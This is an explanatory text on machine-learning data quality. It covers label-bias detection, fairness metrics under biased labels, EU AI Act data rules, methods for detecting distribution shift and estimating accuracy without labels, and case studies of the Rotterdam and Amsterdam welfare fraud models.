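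In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested whether high scores reveal wrong labels. They used the fours and nines in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and relabelled a random 20% of the 5,949 training images of nines as fours. They then trained a small network on these data and averaged each training image's score over all the test images that the network got wrong. With a cut-off of 0.5, they caught almost 90% of the flipped labels (about 1,070) and wrongly flagged 0.40% of the others (about 40).

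The result was weaker on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The researchers flipped 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Flipped labels again had higher scores on average, but many correct ones also scored high. For one misclassified film they examined closely, three of the ten most harmful training films had flipped labels. If a tenth of all the labels were wrong, ten films picked at random would include three or more wrong labels about 7% of the time. Because the network had 11 million parameters, the researchers calculated the Hessian only for its last layer, which may have made the scores less reliable.

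A correct label can also be harmful in this sense. In the original MNIST data, Jørgensen and colleagues found that their network mistook a four for a two, and the training images with the most influence on this mistake included twos that looked like the four. In CheXpert, some of the harmful X-rays had unusual features or artefacts. A high score is therefore a reason to review a record, but not enough reason to change its label.

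Real label bias is harder to find than these planted errors for two further reasons. The researchers flipped labels at random within a class, whereas doctors may miss cases among a particular kind of patient. They also flipped only the training labels, so the test labels could still be used to identify mistaken predictions. In a real dataset, the test labels usually have the same bias as the training labels. When a model correctly predicts diabetes for a patient whom doctors missed, the method counts the prediction as a mistake and attributes it to the accurate training records that led to it. Jørgensen and colleagues leave open whether their approach works on more complex, real-world data.

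### The Data Bias Profile

Other methods measure a whole dataset instead of judging single records. Ceccon and colleagues propose a *Data Bias Profile* with three measures. One is representation difference, the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's. In their employment data, 89% of people are white, so the difference is 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78. Another is the AUC for predicting a person's group from the other inputs.

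The third, separation difference, is meant to detect label bias. It is the average of two gaps:

- the AUC within the advantaged group minus the AUC within the disadvantaged group;
- the chance that the model ranks an advantaged positive above a disadvantaged negative, minus the chance that it ranks a disadvantaged positive above an advantaged negative.

Ceccon and colleagues reasoned that wrong labels make a group's positive and negative cases harder to tell apart, which should raise both gaps. They flipped a growing share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, this time in the test data as well as the training data. Separation difference rose on nearly all the datasets but barely changed on the reoffending data. The other two measures stayed about the same.

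The profile can also help in choosing a remedy. The income data, split by marital status, had a high separation difference, and marital status could be predicted almost perfectly from the other inputs. Removing the input most closely tied to marital status greatly reduced the model's unequal treatment of the two groups. In the employment data, where both measures were low, the same step had almost no effect.

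But a high separation difference doesn't establish that labels are wrong. In the income data, 45% of married people and 7% of the others earn more than $50,000. A model that learns this gives married people higher scores, so it easily ranks a married high earner above an unmarried low earner but has more trouble ranking an unmarried high earner above a married low earner. This difference in ranking would be large even if every label were correct. A low value doesn't rule out wrong labels either. If doctors missed only the patients who need an interpreter, a model could separate the recorded cases perfectly, and the measure wouldn't detect the bias. Ceccon and colleagues give no threshold for too much bias and recommend using the profile to compare datasets.

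### Fairness statistics on biased labels

A common fairness test compares error rates between groups. If the labels are biased, a model can pass this test because it has learned the bias. Suppose each clinic has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have diabetes. West's files are complete, but East's doctors have missed diabetes in the 40 patients who have it and need an interpreter. A model trained on these files learns to give such patients low scores, and it flags only 4 of the 40.

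| | West | East, on file | East, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, flagged | 80 | 48 | 52 |
| Diabetes, not flagged | 20 | 12 | 48 |
| No diabetes, flagged | 90 | 94 | 90 |
| No diabetes, not flagged | 810 | 846 | 810 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The model misses 20% of people with diabetes at the West clinic and 48% at the East clinic. An auditor who used only the clinics' files would call it fair, because its error rates measured against those files are identical at both clinics.

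The result depends on which patients the doctors missed. If they had missed 40 at random, the model would flag about 32 of them, and its true positive rate at East would be 80% both on file and in reality. Its false positive rate would instead look too high on file, because those 32 correct warnings would count as false alarms. The rate at East would appear to be 122 of 940, or 13%, and a model that treated both clinics equally would fail the test.

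Some developers go further and train a model to satisfy a fairness criterion. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl in which several common criteria failed to correct label bias and could make a model worse for most groups. Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group. Measuring those shares doesn't involve the labels, so label errors can't distort the results, which are 17% for West and 14.2% for East. But the measurement alone doesn't show whether the two clinics' shares should be equal.

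### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will soon require developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to look for such problems. Article 10 covers the data for these systems, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text.

The Act requires providers to document their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, which should make them think about proxy labels. They must examine the data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. This applies especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in predictive policing. Training, validation and testing data must also be "sufficiently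 representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Providers must judge this against the system's purpose and the people it will be used on, so data that represent past customers well may not be enough.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* (2026). Article 10 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

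The Omnibus also changed the rules on sensitive data. A developer who wants to compare labels between ethnic groups needs to know people's ethnicity, which European privacy law protects. The original Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems and models. Organisations may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data would be inadequate, and they must delete it afterwards. The extension does not require anyone to look for bias.

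The Act defines neither "bias" nor "representative", and researchers haven't agreed on a meaning either. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, analysed 6,520 articles and found that they use "bias" in different ways, with some treating it as a statistical setting to adjust. Article 10 doesn't specify sample sizes, agreement statistics or limits on error rates, or whether data "free of errors" must match the event that staff recorded or the outcome that the designer cares about.

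Standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute DIN, lists a draft European standard on managing bias, dated November 2026. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set out a plan to have the AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC will skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation goes well, and leave the comments for the next version.

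Some of the gaps may remain even then. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025), Davenport explained why the working group he convenes had not standardised the permission to use sensitive data. One reason was that nobody on the committee knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary", which the Omnibus has kept. The scope of the draft on bias includes bias that a system's providers and users do not want according to their own specification. If a provider specifies that its system should predict cost, it is unclear whether anyone would have to check how well cost measures illness.

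## How to find out that the population has changed

Suppose a music streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will cancel next month. The inputs include age, country, payment method and hours of listening. In the service's labelled test records, 100 of every 1,000 subscribers cancelled. The model flagged 80 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 90 of the other 900. Overall, it flagged 17% of subscribers, and 89% of its predictions were correct. The service wants to know whether the model is still this accurate, but it will have to wait weeks to see who cancels.

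A team using a model can check today whether the model's inputs have changed. This check doesn't establish whether the model has become less accurate, because either can happen without the other.

If a student discount lowers the average age from 41 to 33, and the model is as accurate for students as for everyone else, its accuracy stays at 89%. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on records from each later half-year. Its performance barely fell, but competing monitoring methods, most of which look for changed inputs, raised more alarms than the researchers' own method.

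Now suppose a rival launches a cheaper service for heavy listeners, who the model predicts will stay. The subscribers have the same ages and habits as before, and the model still flags 170 in every 1,000. But 100 of the other 830 now cancel, up from 20. Accuracy falls to 81%, and the model flags only 44% of those who cancel.

Engineers often monitor changes in a model's inputs as a proxy for its accuracy. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, cite earlier research in which measures of input change correlated only weakly with loss of performance.

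### Testing each input

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of records could plausibly come from the same population. For numbers, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of records below each value in the two sets and takes the largest difference. Suppose 40% of old subscribers listened for less than five hours a week, compared with 55% of new ones, and the gap is smaller at every other value. The result is then 0.15. With 1,000 records in each set, chance alone would produce a result above 0.061 only 5% of the time, so listening has almost certainly changed.

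A model with 50 inputs needs 50 such tests. If nothing has changed and the inputs are unrelated, at least one test will raise a false alarm 92% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate of 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.1% for each. The threshold for the gap rises from 0.061 to 0.087, and the chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the inputs are related. Repeating the procedure every day would still produce up to 18 false alarms a year on average.

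The threshold also depends on the number of records. If the service compares its 1,000 old records with only 64 new ones, the uncorrected threshold is 0.175, and the test will often miss a real change of 0.15. With a million records on each side, even the corrected threshold is below 0.003, and the test will detect changes too small to matter. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than whether the test raised an alarm.

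### Telling old records from new

Testing each input separately can miss a change in how the inputs combine. Suppose half of all subscribers are students in both the old and the new records. In the old records, 80% of students and 20% of others are heavy listeners, and in the new records these percentages are swapped. Half of all subscribers are heavy listeners in both periods, so neither input's overall distribution has changed.

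A classifier trained to tell old records from new can find this:

1. Take 1,000 old and 1,000 new records. Ignore who cancelled, and label each record "old" or "new".
2. Train a classifier on half of each set to predict that label from the inputs.
3. Test it on the remaining 1,000 records. If nothing has changed, it can only guess and will get about 500 right.
4. Raise an alarm if it gets 527 or more right, which happens by chance less than 5% of the time.
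5. If there is an alarm, look at which inputs the classifier used.

In the example, the model learns that a student who listens a lot probably belongs to the old records, and it gets about 800 right. Dates and customer numbers have to be removed first, because the model could use them to separate the records perfectly.

The same classifier's probabilities also determine the weights for importance weighting, explained in an earlier section. With equal numbers of old and new records, an old record with a predicted 75% chance of being new gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

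### How many records a detector needs

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) empirically compares methods for detecting such a change. These methods first condense each input, for instance with a trained network, and then run two-sample tests on the results.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested ready-made shift detectors for use on drones. They trained networks to classify aerial photographs from one collection and applied them to photographs from two others. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections. The researchers then gave each detector windows of 16, 32 or 64 of the new photographs.

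Detection rates generally rose with the size of the window, but very unevenly. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two sets instead of taking the largest gap, did well even with 16 photographs. The Hellinger distance had a low detection rate until the windows grew. A detector could also behave differently with another network or collection. The reported rate is the share of changed windows that a detector flagged, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

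Larger windows take longer to fill. A drone that takes a photograph every two seconds needs over two minutes to collect 64. Detectors that assess one photograph at a time avoid the wait, but in this study their AUCs for separating familiar from unfamiliar photographs were only 0.71 to 0.77.

### Estimating a new base rate

If the change is a prior shift, the share of subscribers that the model flags reveals the new base rate. Write t for the model's true positive rate, f for its false positive rate, π for the unknown base rate and q for the share flagged. The model flags a share t of those who will cancel and a share f of the others, so

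q = tπ + f(1 − π), and therefore π = (q − f) / (t − f).

Suppose a model flags 80% of positive cases (t = 0.8) and 10% of negative cases (f = 0.1). If it flags 17% of all cases, the share of positives is π = (0.17 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 10%. If it flags 24% the next month, and t and f have not changed, π has risen to (0.24 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 20%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses this idea with classifiers whose inner workings are unknown, because it needs only their outputs.

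As with the fever example in an earlier section, this works only under prior shift, which leaves t and f unchanged. Suppose instead that the service has attracted more subscribers of the kind the model flags, but flagged and unflagged subscribers still cancel at the same rates as before (80 in 170 and 20 in 830). This is a covariate shift. If the model now flags 24% of subscribers, the true base rate is 13%, and the formula's estimate of 20% is far too high.

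Biased labels also make the estimate less accurate, because they distort the measured values of t and f. A weak model increases the margin of error, because the formula divides by the difference between t and f. With 1,000 new records and 17% flagged, the margin is about 3 percentage points, even if t and f are known exactly. If t were 0.3 and f were 0.2, it would be about 25 points. With the original t and f, if the model flagged only 8% of subscribers, the estimated base rate would be −3%, which is impossible and must result from chance or a false assumption.

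### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A calibrated model's predicted risks can be used to estimate its accuracy on new records without new labels. If a subscriber's predicted risk is p, the model is right with probability p if it flags the subscriber and 1 − p if it doesn't. The average of these probabilities over the new records is the estimated accuracy.

In the test records, 47.1% of flagged subscribers cancelled and 97.6% of the others stayed. If the model now flags 24% of subscribers, the estimate is

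0.24 × 47.1% + 0.76 × 97.6% = 85.5%.

This is right if the change is the covariate shift just described. If a prior shift has instead raised the base rate to 20%, the old predictions are no longer calibrated, and the true accuracy is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 90% = 88%.

Another version uses a confidence cut-off. The model was right about 89% of the old records, so the service finds the confidence level that 89% of them exceed. It then uses the share of new records above that level as its estimate of the new accuracy. Leest and colleagues note that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that P(Y | X) has not changed.

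A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to its accuracy when the inputs are unfamiliar. Checking the model on old records may not reveal this problem, as was the case with the eye-disease networks that D'Amour and colleagues studied.

### Estimating errors from disagreement between models

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. If they give the same answers for new records, the training data probably settled those answers. If they start to disagree, some of them must be wrong, and the model in use may be among them. (PRODEM, the fraud system from the section on late labels, instead trains a second model to predict the first one's errors.)

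Nguyen and colleagues turned this into a monitoring method called D3M:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs instead of a single one. Drawing from this range gives many slightly different versions of the model. Use their average as the model's official answer.
2. Take a random sample of old records that the network did not train on, for instance 50. For each version, calculate the share of records on which it differs from the official answer, and keep the largest share.
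3. Repeat this with many samples of old records to learn what the largest share normally looks like.
4. Do the same with 50 new records.
5. Raise an alarm if the new figure is higher than 90% of the old ones.

Suppose the largest disagreement exceeds 12% in only a tenth of the old samples. If some version disagrees with the official answer on 11 of the 50 new records (22%), the monitor raises an alarm. Once the model is in use, the monitor works without labels or the original training data.

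Versions that differ only in their last layer tend to give the same answer, so D3M also draws each version's answer at random in proportion to its predicted probabilities. If a version assigns 60% probability to one of two answers, it gives the other 40% of the time. D3M therefore partly measures low confidence, which has the weakness described above.

#### What the guarantees cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised method that predicts yes-or-no outcomes and searches all models that fit the training data well enough. If the largest disagreement between any of these models and the official one has not risen, the false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level, here 10%. If it has risen, the method will detect the rise with high probability, given enough new records. Detecting a rise twice as large takes about a quarter as many records. But the official model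 can get worse without any rise in the largest disagreement, and detection is then about as rare as a false alarm, however many records there are.

These results are about disagreement between models, and they support weaker conclusions about error. Those conclusions require that the relation between inputs and outcome has not changed. If it hasn't, and the true rule is among the models searched, then the official model must disagree more with the true rule when it makes more errors. But more disagreement doesn't mean that the official model makes more errors, because the models that disagree with it may be wrong.

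The paper gives a condition under which rising disagreement between two models would imply rising error, but no real shift in the population can meet it. Disagreement would have to rise by at least twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two populations in the share of any kind of record. Records on which the models disagree are one such kind, so their share can't rise by more than that distance. Evidence that rising disagreement means rising error therefore has to come from experiments.

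#### Detection rates

The researchers tested the method on heart patients from different hospitals, on a newly collected set of everyday photographs, and on microscope slides of lymph nodes from another hospital. The model did worse on the new data in all three cases. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with 10 and with 50 new records, at a permitted false alarm rate of 10%.

| Method | Heart patients | Photographs | Slides |
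|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38%, 69% | 40%, 74% | 89%, 99% |
| Detectron (retrains models to disagree) | 24%, 82% | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% |
| Old-against-new classifier | 15%, 98% | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% |
| Test on the model's outputs | 13%, 46% | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% |

No method was best in every test. With 50 heart patients, the old-against-new classifier clearly beat D3M, but on the photographs it raised alarms less often than the 10% expected by chance. The new photographs closely resembled the old ones, and 50 records were too few for the classifier to learn the difference. D3M's results on the heart patients also varied widely between runs. With 20 records, its detection rate over ten runs averaged only 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

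Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with increasing proportions of older patients. Its performance dropped substantially, and every method raised an alarm. D3M's advantage in the hospital data was therefore that it raised fewer needless alarms in the years when the model still worked.

### Population change or broken data

Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, or because the service's software fails to match subscribers with their listening histories and enters zero instead. The inputs look the same either way, but the service should consider retraining its model in the first case and should repair its software in the second. Leest and colleagues show that assuming the wrong cause also makes accuracy estimates wrong.

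One study used public data from a streaming service to simulate both a change in the population and a change in how the same people were recorded. It estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model predicted with the share of its cancellation predictions that were correct. One estimate used importance weighting, which assumes that the population has changed. Another used optimal transport, which pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old labels, as if the same people had been recorded differently. The table gives the average error of these estimates.

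| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their listening data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting fails on the software fault because it gives extra weight to old subscribers who really listened to nothing, and those people cancel more often. When both changes happened, assuming that nothing had changed gave the smallest error, perhaps because the two effects partly offset each other.

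Leest and colleagues propose to recreate each cause separately in the old, labelled records:

1. Find out from the software's logs what went wrong, for example that half the new records lack listening data.
2. Delete the listening data from a random half of the old records, and enter zero as the faulty software does.
3. Compare old and new records on inputs that the fault didn't touch, such as age and country, and weight the old records to match.
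4. Run the model on the altered and weighted old records, and compare its predictions with their labels.
5. Repeat this without step 2. The difference shows how much a repair would help.

On twelve public datasets with simulated missing data, the average error in estimating accuracy was 3.4 percentage points when the researchers assumed no change, 2.6 with ordinary weighting and 1.7 with the combined method. On the streaming data, the errors were 13.5, 4.9 and 3.0 points. These tests assumed that the engineers correctly identified every fault, and errors grew when they missed some.

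The researchers also followed a model through twelve weeks of the streaming data with five added faults. In week 6 the software failed to find the profiles of many subscribers, but fixing this would hardly have improved the predictions. A faulty table of payment methods mattered more. In week 8 the model's performance dropped sharply, and the combined estimate missed it. Leest and colleagues don't know what caused the drop, which also occurred without the added faults and came as the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before.

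### Cases too rare in the training data

A model can also meet unfamiliar cases when the population hasn't changed at all, simply because the training data contained too few of them. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose measuring this before the model goes into use. They divide all possible cases into types, x, and count the training records N(x) of each. For a minimum number of records τ, the blind-spot mass is

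B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all types with N(x) < τ,

which is the chance that a random new case belongs to a type with fewer than τ training records.

For τ = 1, this is the chance that the next record is of a type absent from the training data. The Good–Turing formula estimates it as the number of types that occur exactly once, divided by the number of records. If the service describes subscribers by age band, country, payment method and listening level, and 120 combinations occur exactly once among 1,000 records, the estimate is 12%. This works because any of the 1,000 records could have arrived last, and 120 of them would then have been of a new type.

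Overall accuracy is then

(1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered types + B × accuracy on the others.

If B, the share of cases from poorly covered types, is 30%, and accuracy is 95% on the well-covered types and 60% on the others, total accuracy is 84.5%. Even perfect predictions for the well-covered types would raise it only to 88%.

With τ = 5, Pal and colleagues found a blind-spot mass of about 95%, both in data from wearable motion sensors and in a sample of 275 hospital admissions. These figures depend as much on how the types were defined as on the data. In one set of sensor data, dividing 14 activities further by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 types and raised the blind-spot mass. If every record counted as its own type, the result would be 100%. The hospital types were detailed diagnosis codes, so 275 admissions could hardly have included five examples of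 most of them. The experiments also used each type's share of the sample as its probability, which gives no weight to types that never appeared.

A model won't necessarily get a rare type wrong. A model trained on many subscribers aged 41 and 43 will probably predict correctly for its first 42-year-old. Blind-spot mass is more useful for deciding where to collect data than for predicting how many errors a model will make.

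### When some of the old labels are missing too

A hospital that wants to adopt another hospital's model often has two problems at once. Its patients differ from those in the old data, and the old data contain outcomes only for patients whom doctors tested. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine the corrections for covariate shift and selective labels. The expected loss at the new hospital is an average over the old hospital's patients:

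E[ P_new(X)/P_old(X) × D/P(D = 1 | X) × loss ],

where D is 1 for patients with a recorded outcome and 0 for the rest. An invented example shows why both weights matter:

1. The old hospital has 800 younger patients and 200 older ones. Doctors tested 400 of the younger patients and 50 of the older ones.
2. The model is wrong about 40 of the tested younger patients (10%) and 15 of the tested older ones (30%). Its error rate on the labelled records is 55/450 = 12%.
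3. At the new hospital, 60% of patients are younger and 40% are older. To match this mix, younger patients count 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times and older ones 0.4/0.2 = 2 times.
4. To make up for missing tests, younger patients count 2 times and older ones 4 times.
5. Each tested younger patient therefore counts 1.5 times and each older one 8 times. The total is 40 × 1.5 + 15 × 8 = 180 errors per 1,000 patients, or 18%.

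Correcting only for the missing tests would give 14%, and correcting only for the new mix would give 15%.

Weights as large as 8 make estimates unstable, so Ulichney and Coston first train a model to predict the loss for each patient at the new hospital. They then use the weighted old records only to correct that model's mistakes. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the predicted losses and the errors in the weights, which is much smaller than either error when both are small.

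The method needs four assumptions. Testing must depend only on recorded features, the relation between features and outcome must be the same at both hospitals, every kind of patient must have some chance of being tested, and no kind of patient at the new hospital can be nearly absent from the old one. No one can test the first two assumptions directly with these data.

One test of the combined method, which corrects for both missing tests and differences between patients, used American intensive care records. It evaluated a model trained at one hospital on patients from three others. With simulated outcomes, the combined method had the smallest bias at all three, though at two of them a method that made only one of the corrections had a similar overall error. With real laboratory results, the methods sometimes gave substantially different estimates of the model's error. For a hormone that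 indicates heart trouble, correcting only for missing tests gave clearly lower error estimates at two hospitals than making both corrections. Nobody knows which estimates were right, because the untested patients have no results to check against.

### Why concept shift stays invisible

Ulichney and Coston also simulated a change in the relation between features and outcome. Every method they compared became more biased as the change grew. This was unavoidable, as the example of the streaming service's new rival illustrates. The table compares the service's estimates with the true values.

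| | Estimate before | Truth before | Estimate after | Truth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 89% | 89% | 81% |

The estimates use the share of subscribers flagged and the model's confidence, and neither has changed. A two-sample test finds no difference between old and new inputs, and a classifier does no better than chance at identifying the new records. Different versions of the model disagree as often as before, the training data cover the new subscribers as well as the old ones, and the logs show no faults.

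The same argument applies to any method that uses only old records and new inputs. If the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, the method receives the same kind of data, and so raises an alarm equally often, whether or not the outcomes have changed. If a concept shift coincides with a change in the inputs, the method may raise an alarm, but the alarm can't show that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

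Once outcomes are known, a fairly small sample is enough to detect the change. The service could check 200 random subscribers and raise an alarm when 28 or more have cancelled. It would then raise a false alarm about 4% of the time if the cancellation rate were still the old 10%, and would detect the new rate of 18% about 94% of the time. But the service has to wait for those outcomes, and even a random audit can't shorten the wait here, because some of the subscribers who will leave haven't decided to yet.

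### Failures that raised no alert

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 36 publicly documented failures of AI systems from court records, regulators' files, academic papers, company reports and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert went off, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was among these 19, since crashes and delays trigger ordinary alarms.

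The 53% does not estimate how often AI failures go unnoticed. Five of the 19 silent failures were failures of evaluation itself, which Bajaj's scheme counts as silent by definition. Without them, the figure is 14 of 31, or 45%. The collection also consists mostly of severe cases with documented harm. Failures that an alert caught in time rarely reach a court, which would inflate the share of silent failures, but failures that nobody noticed are missing, which would lower it. One case, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, was ordinary software rather than AI.

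Bajaj also labelled all the cases alone. An outside engineer classified 20 of them and agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure every time, but this agreement did not cover whether an alert had gone off. Only four of the 36 cases involved drift. In Bajaj's main example of drift, developers noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 was answering differently, about a week after the change began. Apparently the model had changed, not the people using it.

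## Three welfare fraud models in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Britain

Welfare agencies that try to predict fraud face many of these problems at once. They know outcomes only for the people they investigated, and they use an official's judgement as the label. Agencies rarely publish enough for outsiders to trace the consequences, but Rotterdam and Amsterdam disclosed their models to journalists, and the British government has published some test results for a model it still uses.

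### Rotterdam

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank them by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Investigators checked documents and sometimes searched homes, and small errors could cost people their benefits. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its source code and, through a mistake by the city, the training data without the labels.

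The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The label recorded whether an earlier investigation had found a breach of the rules. Someone who forgot to report a change in income got the same label as someone who hid it, so even a perfect model would have predicted rule-breaking rather than fraud.

The city had chosen people for investigation at random, after anonymous tips, in themed campaigns (such as one covering all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood) and from the model's own scores. About half of the people in the training data had a positive label, but only around 21% of those picked at random had broken a rule.

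Lighthouse Reports points out that such a mixture can create a false pattern even if no investigator discriminates. With invented numbers:

1. Men and women break the rules equally often.
2. Investigators find a breach in 60% of the cases that start with a tip and in 30% of those from themed campaigns.
3. Tips account for 70% of the women in the files and 30% of the men.
4. The files show breaches for 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51% of the women and 39% of the men.
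5. A model trained on these files learns that women are riskier.

The data included only 52 people under 27. That age group made up 6.93% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880. If 21% of young recipients break a rule, an estimate of that rate from 52 of them has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, even if the city picked them at random. Yet age was by far the model's most important input. When Lighthouse varied only people's ages, the average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, with the youngest scoring highest.

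Lighthouse changed other inputs in the same way. A copy of the data in which everyone spoke poor Dutch produced 2.2 times as many flags as a copy in which everyone spoke it well. A copy in which everyone was a migrant mother produced over five times as many flags as one in which everyone was a single Dutch man. These comparisons are direct evidence of how the model used its inputs. But without the labels, Lighthouse couldn't check whether high-scoring people in each group had broken the rules equally often.

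Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. If that means its investigations find a breach 50% more often, and random investigations find one 21% of the time, about 32 of every 100 people investigated because of the model would have committed a breach and the other 68 would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing".

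Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether certain groups were over-represented among the highest scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Rotterdam says other internal assessments found bias. The city changed the model's inputs four times but could not remove the bias, and it suspended the model in 2021.

### Amsterdam's label and cut-off

Amsterdam wanted to avoid such mistakes when it began designing Smart Check, a model to screen new welfare applications, in 2019. Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators. The city hoped that the model could send fewer applicants to investigators and find problems with a larger share of those it sent.

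Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It had 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. Amsterdam chose a type of model that people can read, like the later pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

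The city conceded that its label was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that over 50% of the labels in the training data were positive. But Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, told reporters that more than half of investigations into applications find no wrongdoing. These figures may cover different cases. If they cover the same ones, some applications were labelled worth investigating even though investigators found nothing wrong.

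The city flagged every application with a score above 0.56. In the ordinary process, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If the training data were half positive and only the base rate differed, the correction for prior shift from an earlier section gives

new odds = (0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) = 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096,

or a probability of about 9%. The city would have been sending people to investigators at a risk of one in eleven. To flag only those with a real risk of 56%, it would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

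The correction makes the doubtful assumption that applications which don't deserve investigation look the same in both populations. Those in the training data had all seemed suspicious enough for someone to investigate, while most new applications are unremarkable. The 7% also reflects caseworkers' choices, including their mistakes. The true risk at a score of 0.56 could therefore be well above or below 9%, but the calculation does show that a cut-off chosen on one population can work badly on another.

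### The first model and the reweighting

Amsterdam first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. For applications the model passed, the evaluation treated the regular caseworkers' judgment as correct. The table gives the error rates that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model.

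| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. Amsterdam chose to equalise the measure in the second row, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers' errors, by contrast, fell more often on women and Dutch nationals.

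These rates also imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. Both figures are far above 7%, so the test used either an unusual set of applications or a much looser standard than caseworkers did. The rates don't show whether the difference between 47% and 60% was real or came from how officials selected and judged people.

The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. An invented example shows the principle:

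1. The data contain 1,000 people with a Western nationality, 500 of them labelled positive, and 1,000 with a non-Western one, 600 of them positive.
2. Overall, 55% are positive.
3. Each Western positive counts 55/50 = 1.10 times and each Western negative 45/50 = 0.90 times.
4. Each non-Western positive counts 55/60 = 0.92 times and each non-Western negative 45/40 = 1.125 times.
5. Both groups now have a weighted positive rate of 55%.

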